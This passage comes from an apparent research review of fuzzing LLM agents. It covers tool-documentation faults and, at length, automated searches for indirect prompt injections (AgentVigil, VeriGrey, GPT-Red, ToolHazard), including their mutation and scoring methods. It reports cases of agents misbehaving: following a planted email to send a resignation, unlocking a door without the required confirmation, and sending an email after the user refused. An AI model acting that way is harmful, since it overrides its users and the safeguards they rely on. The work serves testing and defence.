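| GPT-4o with documentation | 28,824 | 38 | 7,308 | 11 | 113 |
| GPT-4o with documentation and code | 20,440 | 42 | 9,701 | 15 | 163 |
| ToolFuzz | 3,297 | 41 | 2,521 | 622 | 534 |

Milev and colleagues report that ToolFuzz finds twenty times as many erroneous requests as the simpler methods. This holds only for wrong answers, where their counts imply more than forty times as many. All three methods found about the same number of distinct crashes, although ToolFuzz needed only a sixth to a ninth as many requests.

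The gain for wrong answers may also look larger than it is, because the researchers counted requests rather than distinct faults. Many of the 622 requests could stem from the same gap in one tool's description. For crashes, where the researchers did count distinct errors, ToolFuzz had no clear lead.

About 46% of ToolFuzz's reports of wrong answers were false alarms, compared with more than 90% for the simpler methods, but someone still has to read 1,156 reports to find the 622 real ones. Nobody has to check whether a crash is real, though its cause may have nothing to do with the documentation. The most common crashes ToolFuzz found in LangChain tools were HTTP errors, some of which may have come from a server that was down or overloaded.

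The best evidence that ToolFuzz finds real documentation faults is that agents do better once someone fixes them. Milev and colleagues gave GPT-4o the failing requests and asked it to improve the descriptions. They then tested an agent running on GPT-4o-mini on tasks it had to solve with the tools:

| Tool | Original description | Best rewrite without failing requests | Rewrite with failing requests |
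|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 21.5% | 25.4% | 30.4% |
| File management toolkit | 22.2% | 31.9% | 33.4% |
| GitHub toolkit | 62.6% | 64.5% | 68.8% |

Most of the improvement on the file management toolkit came from rewriting alone. The failing requests added only 1.5 percentage points there, compared with 4 to 5 points on the other two toolkits. The GitHub benchmark has 54 tasks, so 4 points on it amount to about two tasks.

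For example, the terminal tool's original description said little more than that it runs shell commands on a Linux machine. Given four differently worded requests for a file's size, the agent issued four different commands, two of which referred to folders that didn't exist. The improved description recommends relative paths and says that the agent may call the tool several times. This led the agent to list the folders first.

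ToolFuzz cannot find every mismatch between a tool's description and its code. Shi and colleagues describe a weather tool that also stores each city the user asks about and reports the query to an analytics service. The tool doesn't crash and the forecast is right, so none of ToolFuzz's checks would fail.

### Changing the documentation itself

ToolFuzz can find only existing faults. To learn how much harm a fault does, a tester has to introduce it and compare the agent's results with and without it. Several teams did this in 2026, including researchers who study how models fill in a tool's parameters.

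AgentPerturb alters one of four things: the user's request, written procedures, context from earlier in the conversation, or the tool contract, meaning the tools' names, descriptions and parameters. There are three types of edit. When Xu and colleagues apply them to the tool contract, they look like this:

- A missing edit removes a tool, one of its actions or a required parameter.
- An incorrect edit introduces a mistake, such as listing a tool as "search-code" when the server knows it as "search_code".
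- A redundant edit adds three to six fake tools that resemble the real ones.

A language model writes each edit, and a second model rejects any edit that changes the goal, makes the task impossible or affects anything except its target. Ten models attempted 25 professional tasks from APEX-Agents, in fields such as law and investment banking, and 25 tasks from Toolathlon, which involve several software applications. Each model tried every task once without changes and once with each of the twelve combinations of target and edit.

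The changes lowered scores by an average of 21.8% on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon. On APEX-Agents, GPT-5.6-Sol lost 5.7% and Claude Opus 5 lost 15.8%, so much stronger models than those in the ToolFuzz study are still vulnerable. But these figures combine changes to all four targets, including the tool contract. In the five models that Xu and colleagues analysed in detail, changes to procedures did the most harm on APEX-Agents, and changes to the user's request did the most on Toolathlon. This counts against checking documentation first.

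Xu and colleagues also compared different edits to the tool contract, using Tencent's Hunyuan-3-High. Replacing a description lowered the success rate by 21.1 percentage points, while removing a tool lowered it by 5.3 points and adding a fake one by 4.3. They suggest that a false description does more damage because it doesn't cause an error, so the agent has no sign that it has misunderstood the tool. This is plausible, but the 21.1-point drop is a net loss of only four tasks out of 19, and the other two drops are a net loss of one task each. With a single run per task, chance could explain much of the difference.

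Agents rarely flagged that something was wrong. In 30 cases, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved a task under normal conditions but failed it after one of the changes, either to the tool contract or to something else. In 27 of them it expressed no doubt about a value or its answer, and it never said that its instructions, context or tools might be at fault.

While AgentPerturb introduces mistakes, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, study the changes that developers make when they update their tools. They examined 9,273 versions of 515 MCP servers and found that 54.6% of the original tools had changed or disappeared by the latest version. They turned the patterns they saw into eleven mutation operators:

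| Level | Mutation operators | Estimated effects on a 10-point score |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Add a tool; replace one; remove one and move its main function elsewhere; add one and revise related descriptions | −0.96; +0.10; −0.13; −0.90 |
| Parameter | Add optional parameters; change types or constraints; remove parameters; change parameters and the tool's description together | +0.08 for removing parameters |
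| Description | Revise the tool's description; revise the parameters' descriptions; revise both | −0.81 for revising the tool's description |

In each round, Claude Opus 4.5 chose an operator and edited the server's source code, and another model tested whether the tool still worked. This process updated 123 servers with 1,272 tools. Twelve models then attempted 201 tasks with the original servers and with the versions produced after three and five rounds of changes. A language model graded the results.

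After five rounds, GPT-5.4's average score fell from 7.23 to 6.24 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 7.22 to 6.18. Claude Opus 4.6's fell less, from 7.15 to 6.77. Some of the weakest models scored about the same throughout because they did badly even with the original tools. Among the three strongest models, planning errors and reasoning errors each rose by roughly a third.

Even an accurate and well-meant change to a tool's description can make an agent perform worse. In one task, a user wants to travel from Beijing to Shanghai by train. The ticket tool accepts either a place name or a station code. At first the agent entered the city names and received all the trains between the two cities. A later version of the description added that another tool could look up the station code. The agent followed this hint, searched for trains between just two stations and missed the rest, and its score fell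 from 10 to 5.

These results are weaker evidence about documentation than they seem, because only three of the eleven operators are limited to descriptions. The other eight change the tools or their parameters. When several operators had changed a server, Liu and colleagues divided the change in score equally among them, so the estimated effects are also rough.

The choice of tasks may also explain part of the decline. Liu and colleagues generated the tasks from the original servers and kept those that looked solvable with them, so any later change was more likely to hurt than to help. They also tested agents on real version histories, where GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 with current servers and 6.63 with older ones. They take this as confirmation, but the score was higher after the real updates and lower after the simulated ones. In both cases, agents probably did best on the version the tasks were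 designed for.

In *RubricRefine*, LeVine, Evers and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller experiment that isolates documentation better, because the tools' code stayed the same. They either cut off the last 25%, 50% or 75% of every description or replaced all the parameter names with "arg0", "arg1" and so on. Both agents used GPT-4o and solved problems by writing code that calls several tools. The plain agent ran its code straight away. The other, RubricRefine, first derived a checklist from the task and the documentation and revised its code to satisfy the checklist.

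| Documentation | Plain agent | RubricRefine |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 71% | 83% |
| Last 25% removed | 38% | 59% |
| Last 50% removed | 37% | 55% |
| Last 75% removed | 35% | 56% |
| Wrong parameter names | 60% | 42% |

Each figure is the average success rate over ten trials. Removing the last quarter of each description cut the plain agent's success rate almost in half. Removing more made little further difference, so the most important details may have come at the end.

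Wrong names harmed the plain agent much less than missing text did, but they harmed RubricRefine more. LeVine and colleagues explain that RubricRefine copied the wrong names into its checklist and then changed calls that would have worked. A documentation error that is minor for one agent can thus be serious for another, and an agent that follows the documentation more strictly may do worse.

### Is the tool's author or the agent at fault?

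ToolFuzz treats a failure as evidence of a problem with the tool or its documentation. *INTENTEST* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025; later renamed *TAI3*) also varies user requests, but attributes failures to the agent. It assumes the documentation is right and tests whether the agent does what the user wants.

TAI3 uses the documentation to divide the possible values of each parameter into classes. For a parameter that specifies a month, the numbers 1 to 12 are valid, 13 is invalid and "last month" is ambiguous. A language model writes a simple request for each class and then rephrases it without changing its meaning. A small model estimates which versions are hardest to understand, and the agent receives only those. TAI3 also records which kinds of rephrasing have caused errors and reuses them for similar parameters.

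Feng and colleagues tested 80 APIs in areas such as finance, healthcare and smart homes. Their main experiment used three small or inexpensive models and allowed five runs per class. TAI3 exposed at least one error in 46% to 85% of the classes, depending on the model, the area and the type of request. A simpler method, in which a model reflected on its earlier attempts, did 0.7 to 19.5 percentage points worse.

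Their example of a smart lock shows why it can be hard to assign blame. The lock's API can give a guest access permanently or between two specified times. Feng and colleagues describe three failures:

- A user asked for an hour of access the next morning, and the agent entered 29 February 2022, a date that doesn't exist.
- A user asked for access every week, which the API doesn't support, and the agent granted permanent access.
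- A user asked for access "tomorrow" without giving a time, and the agent granted it for the whole day.

The first mistake is clearly the agent's, since no tool author should have to explain the calendar. The second is less clearly the agent's. It should have said that weekly access was impossible, but the tool author could have prevented the problem with one sentence of documentation. In the third case, better documentation might have prompted the agent to ask for a time, though many people would expect the agent to ask anyway.

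It seems fair to hold the agent responsible only for what it could have known. If a description is false and nothing in the tool's response reveals this, the tool's author is at fault. The PubMed tool's documentation didn't explain how to search by date, but the response showed that the paper was from 2024, so the agent could have noticed that it didn't match the request, and both the tool's author and the agent contributed to the failure. When a tester has altered the documentation on purpose, as in AgentPerturb, the tool's author isn't at fault, and the result measures only how well the agent copes.

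Developers can also run experiments to find out whether the description or the model caused a failure. They can correct the description and repeat the failing request several times, since a single success may be luck. If the failure disappears, better documentation was enough to prevent it. They can also give the original description to several models. If all of them fail, the description is probably the cause, and if only one does, that model is the more likely cause. The train search would still be a difficult case, because the hint about station codes was true even though removing it would have fixed the search.

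The answer affects who should fix the problem. A corrected description helps every agent that uses the tool, but an agent's developers often have no control over other people's servers. They can use a proxy to replace a bad description before it reaches the model, but they first have to know which descriptions are bad. At the rate Shi and colleagues found, an agent with access to 50 tools would have about five with inaccurate descriptions on average. Its developers therefore also need to test whether it detects when a tool doesn't work as described. The safety rules in agent skills, which a fuzzer called SEFZ tests, raise a similar problem because an agent may read a rule and still break it.

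## The case for scoring mutations by whether they redirect the agent

Broken servers and outdated descriptions cause harm by accident, but an attacker who chooses what the agent reads can do worse. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration in which an automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the browser agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

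Security researchers use fuzzing to look for indirect prompt injection, in which text in a tool's response makes the agent act against its user. They consider a response written by an adversary the worst a tool can return, so they think the fuzzer should search for such text and score each mutation by whether it redirects the agent. How often such text appears today matters little, because an attacker who finds a version that works can reuse it.

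### Where an attacker can write

The fuzzer changes only content that an outsider could plausibly control, not the user's request or the tools' code. For a browser agent, OpenAI lists emails and attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums, social media posts and any web page. An ordinary API response can also carry an attack if one of its fields contains text that an outsider wrote, such as a customer review.

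Older benchmarks specify these places in advance. Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHazard*, find them automatically in simulated applications:

1. Fixed rules and a language model pick out the fields that can hold free text. IDs and timestamps are too constrained.
2. A language model reads the tools' source code to find out which operations write to each field and which ones read it.
3. ToolHazard keeps the fields that have both, because the attacker needs a way to put text in and the agent needs a way to get it out.
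4. ToolHazard looks at how the agent carries out a normal task and drops any field that the agent never reads.

The last step saves money, since an agent can't react to text it never receives. Of 51 simulated applications set aside for testing, only 28 had a field that passed every step.

*MUZZLE* (2026) applies a similar idea to web pages. It uses the path the agent takes to rank the parts of a page as places to plant an attack, then revises the planted text based on what the agent does. It found 44 different attacks on four web applications.

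In ToolHazard, attacks succeeded more often when the agent met them early in a task, whereas the noise in AgentNoiseBench did the most harm in the middle. A tester studying both kinds of input therefore can't rely on one schedule for injecting them.

### Why success alone is a poor guide

The oracle in these tests is a simple yes-or-no check of whether the attack worked. AgentVigil assumes an attacker who can use the agent like any customer and then make that check, for instance by looking for the stolen data in their own inbox. But a yes-or-no result gives the fuzzer sparse feedback. If one in a hundred candidate texts works, a fuzzer with a budget of 100 runs has a 37% chance of finding none, and the failures don't show which text came close.

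Several teams therefore measure partial progress. Zhang and colleagues record which tools the agent calls. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) uses progress along the attacker's intended course of action to train a model that writes attacks. OpenAI gives its automated attacker a full trace of the target's actions and reasoning, including reasoning that outsiders can't see.

In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr had a language model rate the agent's first response from 1 to 10 according to how far it went along with the attack. These ratings give the search more information, but they are often too high. The rating model recognised every attack that worked on GPT-5, but only 29% of the attacks it classed as successful had worked. Automatic judging had the same weakness in *Specification-Based Testing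 of Large Language Models* (2026), where human checks confirmed only 19 of 312 failures that an automated search had flagged. A rating can guide the search, but a tester should confirm success by checking the outcome, for example whether money has left the account.

### How AgentVigil searches

AgentVigil's method comes from tests of chatbots. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) adapted AFL's loop to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its own rules. It started from templates that people had posted online, had a language model vary them, and kept each variant that succeeded. *PROMPTFUZZ* (Yu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to prompt injection. It first gives every seed and mutation operator the same small trial, then devotes most of its testing to the best ones. Its prompts reached seventh place among more than 4,000 participants in a public competition. Both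 fuzzers write directly to a model and read its reply, whereas an agent's attacker controls only part of what the agent reads over many steps.

Wang and colleagues designed AgentVigil for this harder case, and its only feedback is whether each attack succeeded. To compensate, they start with good seed templates, which they collected from earlier research, online sources and human experience. Each template has blanks for details such as the user's task and the attacker's goal, so the fuzzer can reuse it in many situations.

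In each round, AgentVigil picks one of five mutation operators at random and has a small language model apply it:

- Shorten condenses the seed.
- Expand adds context.
- Rephrase changes the wording but keeps the meaning.
- Crossover combines parts of two seeds.
- Generate similar keeps the style and changes the content.

Unlike flipping a bit, each of these operators should produce fluent text.

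AgentVigil then tries the new seed on a sample of tasks, where a task combines something the user wants with something the attacker wants. Each attempt still ends in a yes or a no, but together they give a success rate, so the fuzzer can tell a slightly better seed from a slightly worse one. The score adds a bonus for tasks that no earlier seed had broken:

score = s/n + w × b/n

Here n is the number of tasks tried, s is the number of successful attacks, b is the number of successes on tasks that no earlier seed had broken, and w is the weight of the bonus. Suppose n is 40 and w is 1. A seed that succeeds on ten tasks, all of them broken by earlier seeds, scores 10/40 = 0.25. A seed that succeeds on eight, four of them for the first time, scores 8/40 + 4/40 = 0.30. The bonus resembles AFL's rule of keeping a file that reaches new code, with tasks in place of code.

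Next the fuzzer has to decide which seed to mutate. If it always took the one with the highest score, it might spend the whole budget on variants of an early success and neglect a seed that it had hardly explored. AgentVigil instead uses an upper confidence bound, a rule that adds more to a seed's score the less the fuzzer has tried it:

priority = score + C × √(ln(N + 1) / v)

In this formula, v is the number of visits to the seed, N is the total number of visits to all seeds, and C sets how much the fuzzer favours exploration. (The original also contains a tiny constant, which makes no difference here.)

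Suppose a pool has two seeds, with C = 0.5 and 12 visits in total. The first seed scores 0.30 and has had 10 visits, so its priority is 0.30 + 0.5 × √(2.565 / 10), or about 0.55. The second scores 0.20 but has had 2 visits, so its priority is 0.20 + 0.5 × √(2.565 / 2), or about 0.77. The fuzzer chooses the second seed. If further visits don't raise that seed's score, its priority falls and the fuzzer returns to the first.

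GPTFuzzer warns that this rule can still get stuck on a seed that succeeds early. AgentVigil reduces this risk by counting each new variant as a visit to its parent and all earlier ancestors, so the older members of a large family lose priority together.

### What AgentVigil found

Wang and colleagues tested AgentVigil on AgentDojo, which simulates office, banking, travel and messaging software, and on VWA-adv, which tests agents that browse websites containing text and images.

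| Benchmark | Model attacked | Benchmark's handwritten attacks | AgentVigil's starting templates | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | o3-mini | 38% | 63% | 71% |
| VWA-adv | GPT-4o | 36% | 54% | 70% |

AgentVigil's attacks succeeded almost twice as often as the handwritten ones, but much of the gain came from its starting templates. They account for 25 of the 33 percentage points gained on AgentDojo and 18 of the 34 on VWA-adv. The searches were short, with ten rounds of three new prompts on AgentDojo and ten rounds of ten on VWA-adv, so a longer search might have added more. It would still have needed good starting templates, since a search that started from AgentDojo's own handwritten attacks stopped improving after about four rounds.

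In the final rates, a task also counts as broken if any of several prompts works on it, so a single prompt would succeed less often. On VWA-adv, the five best prompts together broke 60% of the tasks.

These five-prompt sets worked on new tasks but not on every model. With o3-mini, they succeeded on 65% of the AgentDojo tasks that weren't used in the search, compared with 34% for the handwritten attacks. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they succeeded on only 4%, compared with 8% for the handwritten attacks. A low success rate therefore doesn't prove that a model is safe if the fuzzer searched for attacks on a different model.

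### Attacks on newer models

AgentVigil's targets, o3-mini and GPT-4o, are now several generations old. ToolHazard includes newer models but tests them with six fixed kinds of attack and doesn't search for better wording. Its 87 tasks take more than 15 steps on average. The table shows three of the six kinds, using Mou and colleagues' names for them.

| Model | Basic combined | Tool selection | Reasoning criteria |
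|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 59.1% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 32.6% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.2% | 73.3% | 40.0% |

A program checks the final state of the application against a list of conditions and gives partial credit, so each figure is the average share of the attacker's goal that the agent carried out. Earlier benchmarks used the same kind of attack as the basic combined attack, and a tester who relied on it would think all three models nearly safe. The models rank in opposite orders on the other two kinds, with Gemini 3.1 Pro doing best against one and worst against the other. Since no single fixed attack shows which model is weakest, there is good reason to search for attacks against each model separately.

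Studies that search for attacks report very different success rates on similar models. Hofer and colleagues ran a tree search on 80 AgentDojo tasks, and the attacks it found succeeded in less than 5% of attempts on GPT-5. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents PIMiner, which keeps written notes on which strategies have worked on which models and tasks. On 30 AgentDojo tasks, PIMiner succeeded on 53% with GPT-5.1, 40% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 87% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

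Part of the gap comes from different ways of counting successes. Hofer and colleagues repeated each attack six times and averaged the results, while PIMiner revises its attack up to about ten times and needs only one success. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. When Hofer and colleagues instead counted the tasks that an attack broke at least once across four searches, their best result on GPT-5 was 30%.

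With enough computing power, a reward for success alone can train a strong attacker. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model trained against a group of defending models and rewarded for each valid failure it caused. The training used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs. In scenarios that differed from its training scenarios, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human testers.

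More recent models resist prompt injection much better. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, planted instructions succeeded in 3.77% of attempts and attacks directly from the user in about 0.05%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Claude Opus 5 withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios, and that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time in a more general test. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external test of indirect injection. These results are encouraging, but like those for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they depend on how well the attacks suit the model.

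### What attacks reveal about ordinary faults

Critics can object that a search for attacks is a poor test of how an agent copes when a tool breaks. An agent that ignores every planted instruction may still pay a price given in the wrong currency, because that error contains no instruction. Resistance to one kind of attack doesn't even reliably predict resistance to another. Zhan and colleagues compared attacks on what an agent believes with attacks on the course it takes, in more than 11,000 runs on five agents, and found that agents that resisted one kind were often more vulnerable to the other.

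The success rate, like any count of failures from a search, also isn't the probability that something will go wrong in practice. Mou and colleagues describe ToolHazard as a stress test, not a direct estimate of production risk.

Security researchers can accept all this and still defend the search, because ordinary reliability tests miss attacks too. In ToolHazard, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82.8% on the users' tasks without an attack and 81.7% under the reasoning-criteria attack, but under that attack it also carried out 63.2% of what the attacker wanted. A tester who measured only the users' tasks would have seen almost no change.

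The search is also useful without an estimate of risk, because its main purpose is to find attacks so that developers can defend against them. OpenAI trained a new version of its browser agent after its automated attacker found a new class of injections, and it later used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

Mou and colleagues tested whether such training also helps against attacks from another source. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, partly on simulated applications containing ToolHazard's attacks and then tested it on AgentDojo. Attack success fell from 29.2% to 18.3%, while the score on users' tasks rose from 43.1% to 52.1%. Training on attack-free examples alone lowered attack success only to 27.8%, so most of the drop probably came from training on attacks.

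## The case for using tool calls in place of code coverage

AgentVigil records only whether each attack succeeded, so it can't learn from attacks that nearly succeed. Zhang and colleagues argue that a fuzzer should also record the agent's tool calls, because the tools an agent chooses and the order in which it uses them reveal its behaviour, much as the branches a program takes reveal the program's. Their fuzzer, VeriGrey, therefore uses the tool-call sequence, the ordered list of tools an agent called in one run, as its feedback signal.

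### How VeriGrey decides what to keep

VeriGrey first has to record the tool calls. In a Python agent, the tester adds one line of code at each point where the agent runs a tool. Each call then passes through a small wrapper that records the tool's name and arguments, runs the tool and returns the result unchanged.

The search then deals with one user task at a time:

1. VeriGrey builds a pool of planted texts from a fixed template, one for each attack goal.
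2. It runs the agent once with each text and stores the sequences it observes.
3. It picks a text from the pool and decides how many variants to make from it.
4. A language model writes the variants, and VeriGrey runs the agent on each one.
5. If a variant achieves an attack goal, VeriGrey saves it as a finding. If the variant fails but produces a sequence that isn't in the store, it joins the pool.
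6. The search returns to step 3 until the budget runs out.

VeriGrey builds on failed attacks that made the agent do something new, whereas GPTFuzzer kept the variants that succeeded. VeriGrey's approach suits a search where successes are rare, because the pool of attacks to build on can grow before the first one works.

In step 3, a text earns one variant for each of three things its run contributed: a tool that no earlier run had used, a transition (one tool directly after another) that no earlier run had made, and a sequence that no earlier run had followed. Suppose the store contains only the sequence [read_file, scan]. The table shows how VeriGrey would treat three possible next runs:

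| Next run | New tool | New transition | New sequence | Variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [read_file, web_fetch] | web_fetch | read_file → web_fetch | Yes | 3 |
| [read_file, read_file, scan] | None | read_file → read_file | Yes | 2 |
| [read_file, scan] | None | None | No | 0 (not kept) |

If the second of these runs enters the store, a later run that reads three files and then scans gets only one variant, because its sequence is new but it contains no new tools or transitions.

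The rule favours texts that get the agent to use an unfamiliar tool. This makes sense when the attacker wants to send data to a website and the user's task never involves the web. The preference is mild, since the best text in the pool gets only three times as many variants as the worst. Taken literally, the rule would give no variants to a starting text whose sequence repeats an earlier one, so the software presumably makes at least one for it.

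### Whether arguments count as new behaviour

The wrapper records each tool call, including its arguments, in what Zhang and colleagues term a label. They don't specify whether VeriGrey checks for novelty by comparing whole labels or only tool names, and the two methods would work very differently.

If only the tool names are recorded, an agent that reads a secret file produces the same sequence as one that reads source code. Branch coverage doesn't distinguish these two cases either.

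If whole labels count, opening any file for the first time is new behaviour, whether or not it is the secret file. Reading b.py instead of a.py before the same scan would lead to at least two variants. Search queries, e-mails and shell commands are free text and rarely repeat word for word, so VeriGrey would add almost every failed variant to its pool, as a fuzzer without feedback does.

A tester could instead sort arguments into a few classes, such as files inside or outside the project and e-mail recipients known or unknown to the user. This would single out the secret file without treating every file as a discovery. But the tester would have to decide in advance which differences matter, and the search could miss a dangerous call that falls into the same class as harmless ones.

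A tool call's arguments can help the search even if the novelty check ignores them, because VeriGrey passes the failed run's tool calls to the model that writes the next variant. In a test on Gemini CLI, the agent tried to follow planted instructions and failed twice before eventually succeeding. Each attempt used a different shell command, but all of them called the same tool, so the tool name alone would not distinguish them.

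### What VeriGrey found

Zhang and colleagues tested VeriGrey on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. They ran a separate search for each task, with at most 100 runs of the agent, and stopped early if every attack goal had succeeded. Three models served as the agent: GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen-3 235B. In each search, the model serving as the agent also wrote the variants. Comparing two methods across all tasks and models took 582 searches.

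The table gives the average share of attack goals that the agent carried out at least once during a search.

| Model | Method | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Baseline | 16.1% | 40.7% | 34.7% | 78.1% | 37.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | VeriGrey | 48.2% | 87.1% | 68.1% | 100% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Baseline | 9.8% | 65.0% | 14.6% | 78.1% | 36.8% |
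| Gemini 2.5 Flash | VeriGrey | 15.9% | 77.1% | 32.6% | 90.5% | 47.4% |
| Qwen-3 235B | Baseline | 40.2% | 90.7% | 64.6% | 100% | 67.6% |
| Qwen-3 235B | VeriGrey | 63.7% | 100% | 79.9% | 100% | 81.7% |

VeriGrey did at least as well as the baseline in every comparison. AgentDojo grades attack goals by difficulty, and hard ones need more steps or more sensitive actions. On the hard goals, VeriGrey raised the success rate from 11.3% to 43.3% with GPT-4.1, but only from 11.9% to 17.5% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

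These results don't show that tool-call feedback produced the gain, because the baseline also differs from VeriGrey in how it prompts for mutations. Zhang and colleagues wrote the baseline themselves because AgentVigil's code wasn't available. It ignores the tool calls, keeping every variant and mutating each text once. It also asks the language model for a new planted text without saying how the text should relate to the user's task, whereas VeriGrey's mutation operator asks for one that presents the attacker's goal as a necessary part of that task. When the team switched off only the feedback, GPT-4.1's rate fell by 11.1 percentage points, a third of the 33-point gap between VeriGrey and the baseline.

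The team also tested four defences on a third of the AgentDojo tasks, using GPT-4.1. Repeating the user's request to the model after every tool call cut the baseline's success rate from 41.2% to 17.4%, but VeriGrey's only from 69.7% to 65.2%. A tool filter, which has the model list the tools it needs before it starts and blocks all others, removed most of VeriGrey's lead. With the filter, VeriGrey succeeded on 17.4% of goals and the baseline on 12.8%. The filter works mainly by making many attacks impossible, but it also leaves fewer new tools and transitions for VeriGrey to reward.

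On Gemini CLI, VeriGrey achieved nine of ten attack goals and the baseline achieved six. Each method had 50 runs for the five easier goals and 50 for the five harder ones, all on one user task, so the difference of three goals is weak evidence.

A third test used more recent models and OpenClaw, a personal assistant that users extend with skills, which are packages of written instructions and often scripts. Zhang and colleagues took ten malicious skills from OpenClaw's public registry, where anyone can publish. Only one of the original skills got the agent to misbehave. After VeriGrey rewrote them, with up to 20 runs per skill, all ten worked with Kimi-K2.5, nine with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with GPT-5.2. The models' resistance to the original skills therefore poorly predicted their resistance to the rewritten ones. The test didn't include a baseline fuzzer, so it doesn't show how much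 the feedback contributed.

### Rewarding progress towards a particular failure

VeriGrey gives a new sequence the same credit whether or not it brings the agent closer to causing harm. *No Attack Required* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuzzer, SEFZ, that instead rewards progress towards a specified failure. SEFZ tests whether an agent breaks the safety rules written into its skills. For example, a document-management skill might require the user's confirmation before it deletes anything.

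SEFZ mutates ordinary user requests rather than tool responses, for instance by adding urgency, replacing "delete" with "take care of", or having the user agree only vaguely. The tests involve no attacker, and a language model rejects any variant that looks like a jailbreak or prompt injection. The requests can still contain claims the agent can't check, such as that a colleague has already approved.

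SEFZ turns each run into a graph. The nodes are events, such as a tool call, a file access or a request for confirmation. A link between two events means one triggered the other, passed data to it or came before it. Labels mark events that handle outside input, access sensitive data, ask the user for confirmation, change something or use a password or key.

A safety rule then becomes a forbidden path through this graph. For "deletions require confirmation", the path starts at the user's input and ends at a deletion without passing through a confirmation. A language model reads the rule and fills in a short form with the action, its place in the path, the required safeguard and any details. Ordinary code turns the form into a path and checks whether a run contains it.

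To guide the search, SEFZ scores how much of the forbidden path a run has completed:

closeness = (start + end + violation) / 3

Each term is 1 or 0. The first is 1 if the run contains the start of the path, the second if it also contains the end, and the third if an unguarded path connects them. SEFZ combines the score for the rule that came closest to a violation with a bonus for novelty:

reward = 0.7 × closeness + 0.3 × novelty

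Novelty is the share of the run's combinations of event type, link type and label that no earlier run had produced. Suppose that share is 40% in each of three runs of the document skill:

| What the agent does | Closeness | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lists the documents | 1/3 | 0.35 |
| Asks for confirmation, then deletes one | 2/3 | 0.59 |
| Deletes one without asking | 1 | 0.82 |

SEFZ keeps a request if its reward exceeds the median so far. It also uses the reward to choose the next kind of mutation, favoring kinds that have earned high rewards. The software adds a bonus to the reward formula of 50 for a first violation and 10 for a repeated one. Li and colleagues don't explain how bonuses of that size fit a selection rule designed for rewards between 0 and 1.

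The closeness score is coarse. Every run begins with the user's input, so for this rule even a run in which nothing else happens scores one third. An agent that correctly asks for permission, receives it and then deletes the document scores two thirds, whether it almost skipped the question or would never skip it.

Li and colleagues collected 13,433 skills from OpenClaw's marketplace and selected 402 that state explicit safety rules, handle sensitive resources, can change something and include code to run. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, SEFZ found violations in 120 (29.9%). This rate doesn't apply to the whole marketplace, because the sample excluded skills without safety rules. The searches averaged 11 minutes per skill.

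In one case, a smart-home skill required confirmation before unlocking a door, but when a user asked the agent to unlock the front door, it did so at once. The skill's script prompted for confirmation on the command line, where the agent couldn't answer, and treated the missing answer as a yes. The skill also offered a more general command that skipped the check, and the agent used that command. In another case, the agent asked a user to confirm an e-mail, the user refused, and the agent sent it anyway. It reasoned that the user had already agreed by supplying the subject and text.

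Li and colleagues count 26 skills with previously unknown violations that matter for security. Maintainers or the marketplace had confirmed three by the time of submission. Some of the 120 violations may be false alarms. The check is ordinary code, but a language model assigns the labels. SEFZ also runs each request three times and merges the graphs, which could join parts of different runs into a path that no single run took. Li and colleagues report very few errors from imprecise labels but don't give a number.

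The same reward could guide the mutation of tool responses. The path would run from tool data to a payment, with user confirmation as the safeguard. If a planted text led the agent to prepare a payment and then ask the user about it, the text would earn partial credit, whereas AgentVigil would record a failure. The tester would have to know beforehand which outcomes to forbid, so VeriGrey's broader search for new behaviour would still help find unexpected outcomes.

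### Agents, memories and transitions

Tool calls are not the only observable behaviour a fuzzer can count. *FLARE*, which tests systems of several cooperating agents, uses two measures:

coverage within agents = behaviours observed / behaviours listed

coverage between agents = speaking orders observed / permitted speaking orders

A language model compiles both lists from the system's source code. In one application, a script writer, a voice actor, a graphic designer and a director produce a video together. If the agents may choose who goes next, there are two permitted orders, because either the voice actor or the designer can work first. The list of behaviours includes each agent's tasks and three kinds of malfunction, such as a conversation that continues after the work is done.

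*FLARE* changes an agent's model, its temperature or the initial order of the agents, but not tool responses. If a test raises either measure, the fuzzer becomes more likely to choose the same seed and mutation operator again, and otherwise it becomes less likely to.

On 16 applications, *FLARE* covered 96.9% of the permitted orders, compared with 87.4% for the best of three other fuzzers. Within agents, it covered about 91% of the listed behaviours, compared with 90.1% for a fuzzer that only varied the user's input. Both covered every normal behaviour on the list, so further gains could come almost only from triggering malfunctions.

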